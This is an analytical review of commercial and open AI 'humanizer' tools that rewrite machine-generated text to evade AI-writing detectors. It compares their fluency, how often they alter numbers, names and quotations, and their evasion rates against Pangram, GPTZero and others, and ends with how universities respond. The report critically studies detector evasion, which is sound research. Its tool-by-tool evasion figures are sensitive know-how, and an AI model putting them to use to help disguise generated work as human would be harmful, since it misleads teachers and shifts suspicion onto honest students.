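| Best | 8, including Grammarly, QuillBot and StealthGPT | Keeps the tone, vocabulary level and complexity | 26.0% |
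| Middle | 4, including BypassGPT and Surfer SEO | Keeps the message but writes it worse | 14.67% |
| Worst | 7, including Undetectable AI and WriteHuman | Adds nonsense, breaks sentences and often distorts the meaning | 2.67% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the humanized version of a passage over the original when asked which was more fluent and coherent, based on 25 passages per tool. If humanizing made no difference to fluency or coherence, the rate should be near 50%. Even the best tier of tools was well below that, and the worst tier was almost never chosen.

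The best tools had minor faults. Semihuman AI sometimes added personal pronouns, and QuillBot wrote flowery prose with slightly imprecise words. In the middle tier, AIHumanizer.com reduced university-level text to middle-school level and added punctuation mistakes. In the worst tier, Ghost AI broke every sentence into single clauses, and HumanizeAI.io added fictional citations and strings of question marks, so its output looked like an error-ridden draft. One humanized essay contained the phrase "CGSizeMake pp 18-23", which resembles a fragment of computer code with page numbers attached.

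The three authors work for Pangram, which benefits if humanizers look bad, and they assigned the tiers by their own judgment. The win rates agree with the tiers, but they depend on the judgments of another language model, GPT-4o. It may favor prose that resembles its own, in which case a humanizer would score worse for removing an AI model's style even if people liked the result. A blind comparison by human readers would be a better test.

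The ratings are also nearly two years old. The audit rated Undetectable AI's writing at elementary-school level, but version 11 produced abstracts with sentences averaging 28 words. The tool has probably changed, though its output may also depend on the input and settings.

SlashGear's *Do AI Humanizers Actually Work?* reports an undated test in which Undetectable AI's output scored well with detectors despite containing this sentence: "LinkedIn Premium is a profile subscription views which and enhances LinkedIn the Learning." Any reader would notice that error, but a changed date in a smooth sentence is harder to spot, and a fluency score would not detect it.

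### Do the facts survive?

To check whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning, leaderboards compare the two texts' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall content. Texts about the same thing get similar embeddings. Wang and colleagues point out that this comparison can miss the details that matter most. Changing "1.9 billion" to "1.2 billion" makes a sentence false but barely changes its embedding.

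They therefore wrote a program to check specific details. It extracts three kinds from the original and looks for each of them in the rewrite:

- Numbers and dates must keep the same value, so "$1.9 billion" can become "1,900 million" but not "about $2 billion".
- Names of people and organizations survive if a surname, a standard acronym or another distinctive part remains.
- Spans of three or more words in quotation marks must reappear word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation.

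The program counts a detail as altered if it is missing or has been replaced by an exact equivalent that most readers would accept, such as "twenty years" for "two decades". It does not count the loss of a hedge such as "nearly".

Wang and colleagues ran two tests of the program's precision, the share of its flags that were correct, and its recall, the share of real alterations that it flagged. In the first test, the AI assistant that had written the program went through 40 pairs of texts without seeing the program's results. It agreed with all 33 flags and found 37 alterations, of which the program had caught 35. In the second test, a different AI system checked 20 pairs and accepted 26 of 31 flags, a precision of 0.84. Two of the five rejected flags were exact unit conversions. The system also found two alterations that the program had missed, for a recall of 0.93. No person labelled any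 of the pairs, which is a weakness, and the assistant in the first test was checking its own program.

The main test used the 11 tools and 33 source texts of the October 2026 leaderboard cycle. The texts included essays, blog posts, business e-mails and news articles. Only 20 contained a detail that the program could check. In the table, "altered" includes details that a tool dropped.

| Tool | Texts with any altered detail (of 20) | Texts with an altered number or name (of 19) | Numbers altered (of 56) | Names altered (of 23) | Quoted spans altered (of 15) |
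|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIHumanize | 13 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| WriteHuman | 13 | 11 | 13 | 8 | 15 |
| StealthGPT | 11 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 14 |
| Undetectable AI | 11 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| CleverHumanizer | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| GPTinf | 9 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 15 |
| Rehumanize | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| SmartHumanizer | 8 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| HIX Bypass | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| SuperHumanizer | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
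| UndetectedGPT | 7 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 13 |

Each of the 11 tools altered at least one detail in 35% to 65% of the texts. Across all the tools, the program flagged about 12% of the numbers, 14% of the names and 90% of the quoted spans. In the September cycle, which used different source texts, the tools altered at least one detail in 19% to 50% of the texts.

Six of the 15 quoted spans were statements by named people in two news articles. The other nine were not quotations of anybody, and included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion and placeholder achievements in a cover-letter template. The two kinds need separate treatment, because rewording a sample line does no harm, but rewording a named person's statement and leaving it in quotation marks creates a false quotation. With all the quoted spans excluded, HIX Bypass altered a number or name in 11% of the texts, and each of the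 other ten tools did so in at least 20%, with a maximum of 58%.

About 20 texts per tool is too few to rank the tools reliably. The 95% confidence interval is 18% to 57% for a tool at 35% and 43% to 82% for one at 65%, so even the intervals for the best and worst tools overlap. The overall finding is better supported because it holds for every tool in both months. Given the measured precision, some flags are wrong, but too few to account for most of the altered texts.

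The program also misses some kinds of damage. One source advised resting two to three days before an event, and the rewrite advised taking it easy the day before. The program counted the number as retained because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the rewrite. It checks only for details from the original, so it would not detect an invented citation or Juuko's world titles. And since AI wrote the source texts, some of the numbers it counts as preserved may have been wrong from the start.

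An open humanizer preserved numbers and names much better. This 12-billion-parameter model comes in four files, two of which its developer compressed heavily and retrained. Wang and colleagues had each file rewrite AI-styled versions of US federal agency prose. Across the 90 passages with a checkable detail, the files altered 2.0% to 2.8% of the numbers and 0.3% to 1.1% of the names. Between 12% and 19% of the passages had at least one altered detail, or 6% to 11% if quoted spans are excluded. Each passage contained about seven checkable details, compared with fewer than five in a typical commercial source text, so the model had more chances to make a mistake in each one.

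The open model can't be compared fairly with the commercial tools here, because the federal passages are a different kind of writing. A number may be easier to drop from a blog post than from a press release about that number. Still, the open model shows that a humanizer can keep nearly all the numbers and names in a dense text. It did far worse with quotations. It was instructed to keep them unchanged, but it reworded 12 to 14 of the 18 quoted spans, most of which were statements by named people.

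More fluent humanizers also don't seem to be more accurate. In the January 2025 audit, StealthGPT was in the best tier for fluency and HIX Bypass in the worst. In October 2026, StealthGPT altered a number or name in 10 of 19 texts and HIX Bypass in only two. The tools may have changed a lot in between, or tools that write more fluently may also change more details. The two studies used different texts, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a buyer would be wrong to treat fluent prose as evidence that the facts are intact.

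### Must evasion cost quality?

Changing a text to get past a detector seems likely to damage it. Each changed word could introduce an error, and a developer who cares only about the detector's score has no reason to stop when the prose gets worse. If so, the tools that evade detection best should do the most damage.

The broadest laboratory evidence comes from *TH-Bench*, in which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six academic rewriting methods against 13 detectors. They concluded that evasion, text quality and computing requirements trade off against one another, and called this an apparent "impossibility triangle". The table shows some of their results for AI-written essays. RADAR, unlike Fast-DetectGPT, is a trained detector.

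| Rewriting | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Similarity to the original | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC | RADAR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| General model given instructions | 16.6 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| One paraphrase with DIPPER | 33.7 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Repeated paraphrasing | 58.2 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Targeted synonym replacement | 62.5 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.93 |

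Zheng and colleagues treat lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text. They measure similarity by comparing embeddings, with a score of 1 meaning identical. Some of the results fit a trade-off between evading detection and preserving the text. The general model's rewrites stayed fluent and close to the original, and both detectors separated them from human text slightly better than before. Repeated paraphrasing made Fast-DetectGPT less accurate but lost much of the original meaning.

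Targeted synonym replacement fits the trade-off between evasion and quality less well. It lowered Fast-DetectGPT's performance by far the most, yet its output scored as similar to the original as a single DIPPER paraphrase did. Its output also had high perplexity, usually a sign of poor fluency, but perplexity is a poor measure of fluency here because Fast-DetectGPT looks for predictable wording. A rewrite that evades it is likely to be less predictable, and so to score as less fluent even if it reads well. Part of the measured trade-off therefore comes from using perplexity to measure fluency. The similarity scores avoid this problem but, as the fact audit showed, may miss wrong names and numbers.

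Lower quality also didn't guarantee better evasion. Repeated paraphrasing damaged the essays most, yet the detector RADAR distinguished the results from human writing slightly better than it had the unaltered AI essays. Zheng and colleagues then added quality constraints to three of the methods, and report that the text improved without becoming easier to detect. If so, the original methods had damaged the text unnecessarily, and had not reached the point where a developer must give up some evasion to improve quality.

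Pangram says that the more fluent a humanizer's output is, the more likely its detector is to catch it, and that most of the humanized texts it misses are so garbled that they barely resemble English. This would be good news for Pangram, since a teacher would spot the garbled texts anyway. Its August 2025 figures, grouped by the audit's quality tiers, give the claim some support. On average, Pangram caught 98.9% of the output from seven best-tier tools, 99.9% from three middle-tier tools and 94.7% from three worst-tier tools. But the differences are small, the middle tier had the highest rate, and Pangram caught everything from Ghost AI, one of the worst-tier tools.

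Even if the pattern is real, it may come from how Pangram builds its detector. Masrour and colleagues trained their detector on the output of good humanizers and left out the bad ones, because including them produced more false positives. Pangram also says it has chosen not to try to catch gibberish. A detector trained on fluent rewrites should be better at catching them, and one trained differently might show the opposite pattern.

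Masrour and colleagues trained a humanizer against their own detector by fine-tuning GPT-4o on rewrites from the best-tier tools that the detector had missed. Its output had a fluency win rate of only 14.13%, about the same as a middle-tier tool and well below the best-tier average of 26%. The rewrites that evaded the detector may have been less fluent than the rest, which would support a trade-off between evasion and fluency. But fine-tuning may also have made GPT-4o a worse writer regardless of which examples it saw. To find out, they would need to train a second humanizer on best-tier rewrites that the detector had caught, and compare the two.

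Wang and colleagues tested this idea on commercial tools by measuring the correlation between the share of details a tool kept and its average "human" score from seven detectors. Before the main analysis, they decided that a Spearman correlation of −0.5 or lower, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, would count as support. The result was −0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to 0.08, so it met neither condition. A negative correlation is consistent with a trade-off, but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out no relation.

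A sample of 11 is too small to settle the question. At that size, a Spearman correlation has to be beyond about ±0.62 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate trade-off.

The published interval also leaves out how much the result might change with other humanizers. Wang and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the source texts while keeping the same 11 tools, so it covers only the variation between texts. A standard approximation that treats the tools as a random sample gives a wider interval, from about −0.83 to 0.19. Even that may be too narrow if some of the brands share an engine.

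The correlation also depends heavily on individual tools. StealthGPT altered many details but evaded detection only moderately well, and recalculating from the published counts without it strengthens the correlation to about −0.7. Leaving out Undetectable AI and Rehumanize instead, the two worst evaders in that cycle, weakens it to about −0.2. Both altered at least one detail in about half of the texts, so poor evasion did not guarantee accuracy, but they altered fewer details in total than most of the other tools.

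Comparing companies can also hide a trade-off between evasion and text quality within each product. A company with better engineers might make a tool that evades more and damages less than its rivals' tools, even if raising that tool's evasion score further would still damage the text more. Across companies, evasion and quality could then look unrelated or even rise together.

Wang and colleagues also compared the four files of the open model to look for a pattern within one product. Retention ranged only from 0.964 to 0.972 and evasion from 0.73 to 0.75. The files differ in how their developer compressed and retrained them, not in how hard they were pushed to evade detection, so comparing them shows little about what a text loses as evasion improves. A better experiment would train several versions of one humanizer, pushing each one harder to evade a detector, run them all on the same texts,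 and have people check the facts and the prose.

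## How often does humanized text pass, and who is flagged instead?

In some published tests of humanizers, a detector caught every humanized text, while in others it missed nearly all of them. Thomas's *Detecting AI-Humanized Text*, published on the website of the detector company GPTZero, compares the company's detector with two rivals. The table gives the main results, with the share of AI-written texts that each detector missed after humanizing.

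| Test | Date | Texts | Humanizer | Detector | Threshold | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masrour and colleagues | January 2025 | Student essays | Best-tier tools | GPTZero | Default | 65.5% |
| | | | | Binoculars | Default | 70.3% |
| Jabarian and Imas | August 2025 | Six everyday genres | StealthGPT | GPTZero, API version 2 | Not stated | 26% to 77% |
| | | | | Originality, Turbo | Not stated | 2% to 21% |
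| | | | | Pangram, May 2025 | Not stated | 0% to 5% |
| Pangram | August 2025 | Not stated | 20 tools | Pangram | Not stated | 0% to 9.7% |
| Thomas | Undated | News, essays, reviews and others | 12 or more tools | GPTZero 3.15b | Not stated | 6.5% |
| | | | | Originality, Lite | Not stated | 42.7% |
| | | | | Pangram 3 | Not stated | 49.8% |
| *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* | August 2026 | Journal abstracts | Undetectable AI 11 | Pangram 3.2 | 0.50 | 96.6% to 98.5% |
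| | | | | GPTZero | 0.50 | 96.0% to 96.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | October 2026 | 33 texts of seven types | 11 tools | Seven commercial detectors | None | Average "human" score of 0.13 to 0.96 |

The ranges for Jabarian and Imas cover different genres and AI models, those for Pangram and the leaderboard cover different tools, and those for the abstracts cover two publication periods.

Half of these tests come from companies that sell detectors. Masrour and colleagues work for Pangram, which also ran the August 2025 test of 20 tools, and Thomas's figures come from GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, declare no conflicts of interest. The University of Notre Dame researchers who ran the abstracts study thank Pangram for the use of its software, but they published a result unfavorable to the company. Wang and colleagues took their commercial scores from a public leaderboard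 called the AI Humanizer Benchmark and don't say who runs it.

### Thresholds and baselines

Part of the disagreement comes from where each tester set the threshold. At default thresholds, Masrour and colleagues found that humanizing cut GPTZero's detection rate on AI essays from 95.6% to 34.5%, and that of Binoculars from 94.4% to 29.7%. They used only the humanizers they had rated best for fluency. GPTZero's default threshold wrongly flagged only 1.5% of human essays. When they reset it to allow a 5% false positive rate, GPTZero caught 60.0% of the humanized essays, although the detector and humanizers were otherwise unchanged.

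Fixing the false positive rate at 5% changed very little for Binoculars, because its default threshold already flagged 5.4% of the human essays. At the 5% rate, it caught 28.2% of the humanized essays. The two detectors look about equally easy to evade at their default thresholds, but at equal false positive rates GPTZero caught twice as many humanized essays.

A miss rate also means little without the rate for the same texts before humanizing. In a separate experiment on US federal agency prose, Wang and colleagues set each detector to a 5% false positive rate and tested it on AI drafts before and after an open humanizer rewrote them. Fast-DetectGPT missed 92% of the drafts before humanizing and 80% after, so the humanizer had made the text slightly easier to catch, even though the 80% rate alone would suggest that it worked. For Binoculars, the miss rate fell from 95% to 92%.

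The October 2026 leaderboard cycle included no human-written texts. If a detector on the panel tended to label everything human, every humanizer would get a good score from it. The leaderboard can therefore rank humanizers against each other, but it can't show the detectors' false positive rates.

### The StealthGPT test

Jabarian and Imas ran the largest independent test. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four AI models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each write a counterpart to every passage. They then ran all nearly 8,000 AI passages through StealthGPT's default rewriting service. The table averages their miss rates over the four models.

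| Genre | Average words in human passages | GPTZero missed | Originality missed | Pangram missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 66% | 7% | 3.5% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 63% | 12% | 1.3% |
| Blogs | 199 | 52% | 3% | 0.9% |
| News | 460 | 47% | 6% | 2.4% |
| Résumés | 790 | 56% | 7% | 0% |
| Novels | 967 | 57% | 3% | 0% |

Short texts were somewhat harder for Pangram, but the choice of detector mattered far more than length. GPTZero missed more than half of the humanized novel excerpts, which were around a thousand words each, while Pangram missed none.

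GPTZero's miss rate also depended on which model wrote the original text. It missed 26% of humanized résumés from Gemini and 69% of those from Claude Sonnet 4. For novel excerpts, it missed 44% from Gemini and 77% from Claude Opus 4. A test that uses only one source model can therefore produce a miss rate far from the average.

Jabarian and Imas don't state which threshold they applied to the humanized passages. If they reused the thresholds they had tuned for each genre, Pangram's figures for short texts make it look better than it is. Its tuned threshold for restaurant reviews was 0.0021 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a review would have counted as caught even if Pangram scored it as almost certainly human. The zeros for novels and résumés don't have this problem, because their tuned thresholds were at or very near 1.

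Jabarian and Imas propose that a customer compare detectors by first choosing a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will accept, and then checking how much AI text each detector misses under that cap. On ordinary AI text with a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.35%, while Originality missed between 0.8% and 23% depending on the AI model. GPTZero missed all of it because it had scored 0.71% of the human passages above 0.9, apparently at the very top of its scale, so it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed under 3%.

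They also worked out what a customer pays for each AI passage that a detector correctly flags. That is the price of one check divided by the detection rate, or

cost per detection = price per passage ÷ (1 − FNR).

Averaged over the six genres, the cost before humanizing was 2.3 cents for Pangram and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. When the same formula uses the detectors' miss rates on StealthGPT text, the cost stays at about 2.3 cents for Pangram and rises to about 13 cents for GPTZero.

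### Tests by companies with something to sell

Pangram and GPTZero have both published tests on humanized text, and the results are hard to reconcile. Pangram reported detection rates of 90.3% to 100% across 20 tools, averaging 98%. It also cites an outside comparison in which Pangram caught 97% of humanized text and GPTZero caught 46%. Thomas tested 1,000 texts from at least a dozen tools and found nearly the reverse, with GPTZero catching 93.5% and Pangram 50.2%.

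Both could be accurate, since they describe different tests. Each company chose its own humanizers and source texts. A company also knows which humanizers it has trained its detector on, so it can easily end up testing on text that its product handles best. The detector versions differ too. Thomas's test used Originality's "Lite" model, whereas Jabarian and Imas used its "Turbo" model, which missed far less humanized text in their test.

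Thomas also gives no false positive rate, so the 93.5% can't be compared with anyone else's detection rate. Pangram says it has internal models that catch humanized text almost perfectly, but that it doesn't release them because they flag more human writing.

Independent research supports one of Pangram's figures. The company reported missing 4.4% of StealthGPT's output in August 2025, and Jabarian and Imas found miss rates between 0% and 5% for the same tool at about the same time. This makes Pangram's other figures from that month more believable, but they may not hold for later humanizers.

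Rankings of humanizers have worse problems, including conflicts of interest among their publishers. lisabraswick's *Why Walter Writes Outperforms Every AI Humanizer We've Tested* reports that Walter Writes consistently gets "human" scores above 99% from four detectors, including Turnitin. The post's full title discloses that it is "From the Team That Built It".

*Best AI Humanizer (August 2026)* (aihumanizers, 2026), published on the same newsletter platform, tested 19 configurations of various tools and praised Clever AI Humanizer, though another tool had a higher raw score. Clever's rewrites averaged a 9.6% AI score on GPTZero and 37% on another detector, ZeroGPT. The review dismisses the ZeroGPT result because, it claims, ZeroGPT penalizes the formal style that student papers require. It may be right, but a student whose teacher uses ZeroGPT would still have a problem. Clever's rewrites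 passed both GPTZero and Originality 65% of the time.

AI Humanizer Benchmarks' *Best AI Humanizer* (2026) looks more rigorous. It is a different leaderboard from the AI Humanizer Benchmark that supplied the October scores. It calls itself independent, publishes its scoring formula and offers its data for download, but its page names no operator. In September 2026 it ranked seven tools and put GPTHuman first, with 88.28 points out of 100. The page repeats this result in nearly every section, so it reads more like advertising than a test report.

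The formula gives 42% of the weight to passing detectors, 32% to keeping the meaning, 16% to readability and 10% to consistency. GPTHuman's lead doesn't depend much on these weights. Undetectable AI came second and kept the meaning better, at 87% against 77%, but it would take first place only if meaning counted for about 58% of the total, with the weights for readability and consistency unchanged. Any bias would more likely come from the choice of tools, texts and detectors, or from the penalties. NoteGPT, for example, passed detectors more often than Undetectable AI but lost eight points for faults in its output. GPTHuman isn't among the 11 tools in the October leaderboard cycle, so those scores can't confirm its position.

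### Why do the results for Undetectable AI conflict?

Published results conflict most sharply on Undetectable AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, version 11 of the tool got about 97% of AI-written abstracts past Pangram and 96% past GPTZero. In October 2026, Undetectable AI came last among the 11 tools for which Wang and colleagues give leaderboard scores.

| Tool | Average "human" score from seven detectors |
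|---|---|
| WriteHuman | 0.96 |
| UndetectedGPT | 0.87 |
| CleverHumanizer | 0.81 |
| AIHumanize | 0.79 |
| GPTinf | 0.79 |
| HIX Bypass | 0.77 |
| SuperHumanizer | 0.74 |
| SmartHumanizer | 0.69 |
| StealthGPT | 0.60 |
| Rehumanize | 0.18 |
| Undetectable AI | 0.13 |

A score of 1 would mean that all seven detectors were certain a person had written every text. The two results could differ because of the length or type of the texts, the AI model that wrote them, the humanizer's mode, the product versions tested, or how the testers measured evasion.

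The measure of evasion is the easiest of these to rule out. The abstracts study counted a text as caught if it scored at least 0.50, while the leaderboard averaged the scores without a threshold. This difference matters little because few humanized abstracts scored just under 0.50. The 336 abstracts that an AI model wrote from scratch for articles published between 2023 and 2025 had a mean Pangram score of 0.033 after humanizing, with a standard deviation of 0.178. Eleven texts scoring 1 and the other 325 scoring 0 would give those values. No ordinary threshold would have caught those 325, and all 336 together would have averaged about 0.97 on the leaderboard's "human" scale.

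Text length is an unlikely explanation. The humanized abstracts averaged 229 words, and Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed only about 1% of humanized blog posts of around 200 words. Those posts were humanized with StealthGPT, not Undetectable AI, so the comparison shows only that around 200 words can be enough for Pangram to detect humanized text.

The type of text could explain some of the gap, because detectors perform especially poorly on scientific prose. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages that AI models wrote to imitate specific authors, with no humanizer involved.

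| Genre | Pangram missed | GPTZero missed | Originality missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

When the models wrote from a plain request instead, each detector missed 1% or less overall, and scientific writing was no exception. So scientific text is easy to detect when a model writes it plainly, but it seems to become hard to detect more quickly than other text once the model tries to sound like a particular person. Similarly, before the abstracts were humanized, Pangram caught 97% of those that AI had written from scratch.

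The AI model that wrote the source text may also have contributed. The Notre Dame researchers used only Gemini 3 Flash, while the leaderboard's texts came from six models. In Epoch AI's tests, Pangram missed 48% of the scientific imitations written by a newer Gemini model, compared with 12% for Claude and 15% for GPT-5.5. Each rate is based on only 33 passages.

Detector updates are a strong candidate explanation for the difference. The abstracts study used Pangram 3.2, the last version before the update that improved its detection of humanized text. The October score is an average of 0.13 over seven detectors. If those included both Pangram and GPTZero, at least one of the two must have scored the tool's output differently than in the abstracts study, because two scores of about 96% human would alone bring the average to at least 0.27. Wang and colleagues don't name the seven detectors,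 so the panel may not have included both, but an average this low requires nearly all seven to have recognized the text as AI.

Timing alone can't explain the difference, because Undetectable AI passed detectors 82% of the time on the rival leaderboard a month earlier. Two other tools appear on both lists, and they did about equally well on each. WriteHuman passed 84% of the time on AI Humanizer Benchmarks in September and scored 0.96 on the other leaderboard in October. The figures for HIX Bypass were 70% and 0.77. If the October panel had simply been stricter, these two tools should have done badly too.

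Something specific to Undetectable AI must therefore have differed. Detector makers may have trained on its output in particular, since it is one of the best-known humanizers. The October testers may have used a different mode, or the company may have released a version that performed badly. The Notre Dame researchers used the same mode for every text, though the tool offers several, and neither leaderboard's published scores show how much the mode matters.

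The available data can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone would have to run the same abstracts and essays through several modes of one version of Undetectable AI and score the results with both the old and the new detectors, but the old detectors may no longer be available to outsiders.

In an earlier test, in August 2025, Pangram reported missing 9.7% of Undetectable AI's output, its worst result among the 20 tools. Across tests within about 14 months, the brand's success rate has been about 10%, 97%, 82% and 13%. Any one of these figures would give a buyer or a university a poor guide to how the tool would do next term.

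### Editing compared with evasion

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* also measured how often detectors flag people who use AI only to improve their wording. The researchers started with 800 English abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Half came from 2013 to 2015, years before ChatGPT, and half from 2023 to 2025. They dropped very short and very long abstracts, and those without an accessible article, which left 642.

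Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each abstract. For the lightest, it rewrote the abstract without seeing the article. For the second, it rewrote the abstract with the article as context. For the third, it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers scored all the texts with Pangram and GPTZero, ran them through Undetectable AI, and scored them again. The table gives the share each detector flagged.

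| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published original | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Light edit of the abstract | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Edit using the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions, humanized | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

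Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the light edits and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%, but each flagged less than 5% of the AI versions after humanizing. Changing the threshold would not protect the people who only edit. On the recent abstracts, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of light edits it flagged only from 85% to 80%.

The researchers labelled every published original as human and every Gemini version as AI, without establishing who had really written each abstract. The human label is safe for the older abstracts, since language models couldn't write a usable abstract then. It is less safe for the recent ones, because some of their authors probably used AI. The researchers therefore call the 14.9% and 8.9% figures flag rates, not false positive rates.

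We don't know how many of those flags are mistakes. Among the recent originals, Pangram flagged 27% of abstracts in theology and 24% in political science, compared with 10% in computer science and 2% in chemistry. In the older set, it flagged none of the 152 abstracts from theology and political science, so the prose style of those fields a decade ago did not trigger flags. Either more of the recent authors used AI, or the way people write in those fields has changed since.

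Finding no false flags in 306 older abstracts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. Detectors are also trained on human text from that period. Masrour and colleagues, for instance, trained theirs partly on scientific papers from before 2022. If Pangram's or GPTZero's training data included some of these abstracts, the detectors had an advantage they wouldn't have with a new essay.

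Whether a flag on a light edit is an error depends on the rules. Gemini wrote the final words, so a university that bans all generative AI could call the flag correct. Under a rule that allows help with language, the flagged writer did nothing wrong. The researchers warn against combining the 64% to 80% flag rates and the 96% miss rates into a single accuracy figure, because light edits are counted as human work in the first and as AI text in the second.

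"Light" also understates the editing, since the researchers told Gemini to rewrite the abstract so that it sounded better and more human, and to make at least some changes. They describe this as closer to light rewriting than to correcting grammar. Someone who accepts a few suggested corrections and keeps the other sentences would presumably be at less risk, but the study didn't test that. It also reduced Pangram's output to a yes or no, although Pangram has intermediate labels for AI-assisted text, and a teacher might react differently to "lightly AI-assisted" than to "AI".

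Abstracts are also a poor stand-in for student essays. They are short and dense, and the professionals who write them have usually revised them several times. A first-year student's essay has a different vocabulary and more variation, and detectors might do better or worse on it. The direction of the main result is probably more reliable than its size, since other tests also found that some humanizers defeat some detectors. But the result doesn't establish that 64% of students who polish an essay with AI will be flagged.

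The researchers also asked a general-purpose model, GPT-5 Nano, to act as a detector. Humanizing hardly changed how often it caught the AI versions of the older abstracts, which was 65% before and 70% after. But it also flagged 47% of the originals from 2013 to 2015, and a detector that flags so much text can easily resist humanizers without being accurate.

People who used no AI had nothing to gain from a humanizer in this study, because neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the older originals. After the researchers ran those 306 abstracts through Undetectable AI, Pangram flagged one (0.3%) and GPTZero flagged four (1.3%), though these increases may be due to chance.

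### Who is behind the flags?

Suppose a university receives 1,000 texts. Students wrote 600 without any help, wrote 300 themselves and had AI edit them lightly, and had AI write the other 100. The table applies Pangram's flag rates for the 2013 to 2015 abstracts, where the human labels are reliable, to these texts.

| Group | Texts | Flags if nobody humanizes | Flags if all 100 generated texts are humanized |
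|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Lightly edited | 300 | 193 | 193 |
| Generated | 100 | 97 | 1 or 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | About 195 |

Humanizers reduce the share of flags that fall on students who had AI write everything from a third to below 1%. More than 99% of the flags then fall on students who wrote their own text first. If anything, the table overstates the detector's performance, because the 1.5% rate pools all three AI versions. Pangram caught none of the 306 humanized abstracts that AI had written from scratch.

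In general, the share of flags that fall on a group g is

share(g) = n(g) × r(g) ÷ Σ n(k) × r(k),

where n is the number of texts in each group, r is the rate at which the detector flags them, and the sum runs over all the groups. A humanizer lowers r for the people who use it and leaves everyone else's rate alone. The flags that remain then shift toward people who weren't trying to hide anything, even though the detector itself is unchanged and makes no more mistakes about them than before.

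Only an extreme mix of students would reverse these numbers. Pangram was about 43 times as likely to flag a lightly edited abstract as a humanized one, so humanized texts would have to outnumber lightly edited ones by about 43 to one for the two groups to receive equal numbers of flags. More realistic changes make a moderate difference. If only half of the students with generated texts used a humanizer, about 49 of them would be flagged, or a fifth of the total.

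The share of flags that fall on generated text depends heavily on how well the humanizer works. The October leaderboard suggests that Undetectable AI would by then have failed much more often. If it got only 13 of the 100 generated texts past the detector, the other 87 would make up 31% of all flags, nearly the same share as if nobody had used a humanizer. To judge how likely a flagged text is to be generated, a university therefore needs to know how well current humanizers work against its own detector, and this may change during the term.

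The zero for students who used no AI is the least certain entry. If the actual false positive rate were 1%, the highest rate consistent with the older abstracts, six of these students would be flagged, compared with one or two who had humanized an entire essay. The rate also depends on the detector and the genre. Epoch AI found no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero among 495 human passages from before 2022, but Originality flagged 19. Sixteen of those were fiction, about a tenth of the human fiction it was tested on.

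### How have universities reacted?

In October 2026, Chopra reported in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that American universities were turning away from detectors when chatbots had made large-scale cheating easier than ever. Other institutions, including some universities in Hong Kong, still use them.

CELT, the University of Kentucky's center for teaching, doesn't recommend detectors for assessing students' work, and the university has no institutional license for one. This is weaker evidence of a trend away from detectors than a university cancelling one it had used.

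Several of the center's reasons would apply even if humanizers didn't exist. A detector can't point to a source the way a plagiarism checker can. Uploading a student's essay may violate privacy law or the student's rights over the work. Teachers may also trust a numerical score too much, even when they know that detectors make mistakes.

The center also notes that detectors usually miss AI text more often than they flag human text, and it warns of a "scrutiny asymmetry effect", in which some students have their work closely examined while others don't. It adds that a score can't show whether AI wrote a paragraph or only tidied the student's draft. The Notre Dame researchers similarly conclude from their data that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct, and that a university should also look at the drafting history.

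The University of Kentucky CELT says that tracking the writing process, which some people have proposed as a less harmful option than detectors, has its own limitations and risks. Autotypers, for example, can fake a drafting history. The center also strongly discourages teachers from hiding instructions in an assignment to trap students who paste it into a chatbot, because this sets teachers and students against each other.

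The center's practical advice is mostly about assignments. Teachers can divide a long project into stages, have students talk about their work, or move some of the writing into class. The center doubts that any take-home assignment can be made AI-proof. It considers watching students work the only concrete way to verify whether they used AI, but concedes that this doesn't suit every kind of assessment.

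## Does a text that beats one detector beat the others?

A university that distrusts its detector may consider paying for a second. The second detector helps only if it catches texts that the first one misses. If both have the same weakness, a humanizer that beats one will usually beat the other. The protection from using several detectors therefore depends on how often a text that beats one also beats the others.

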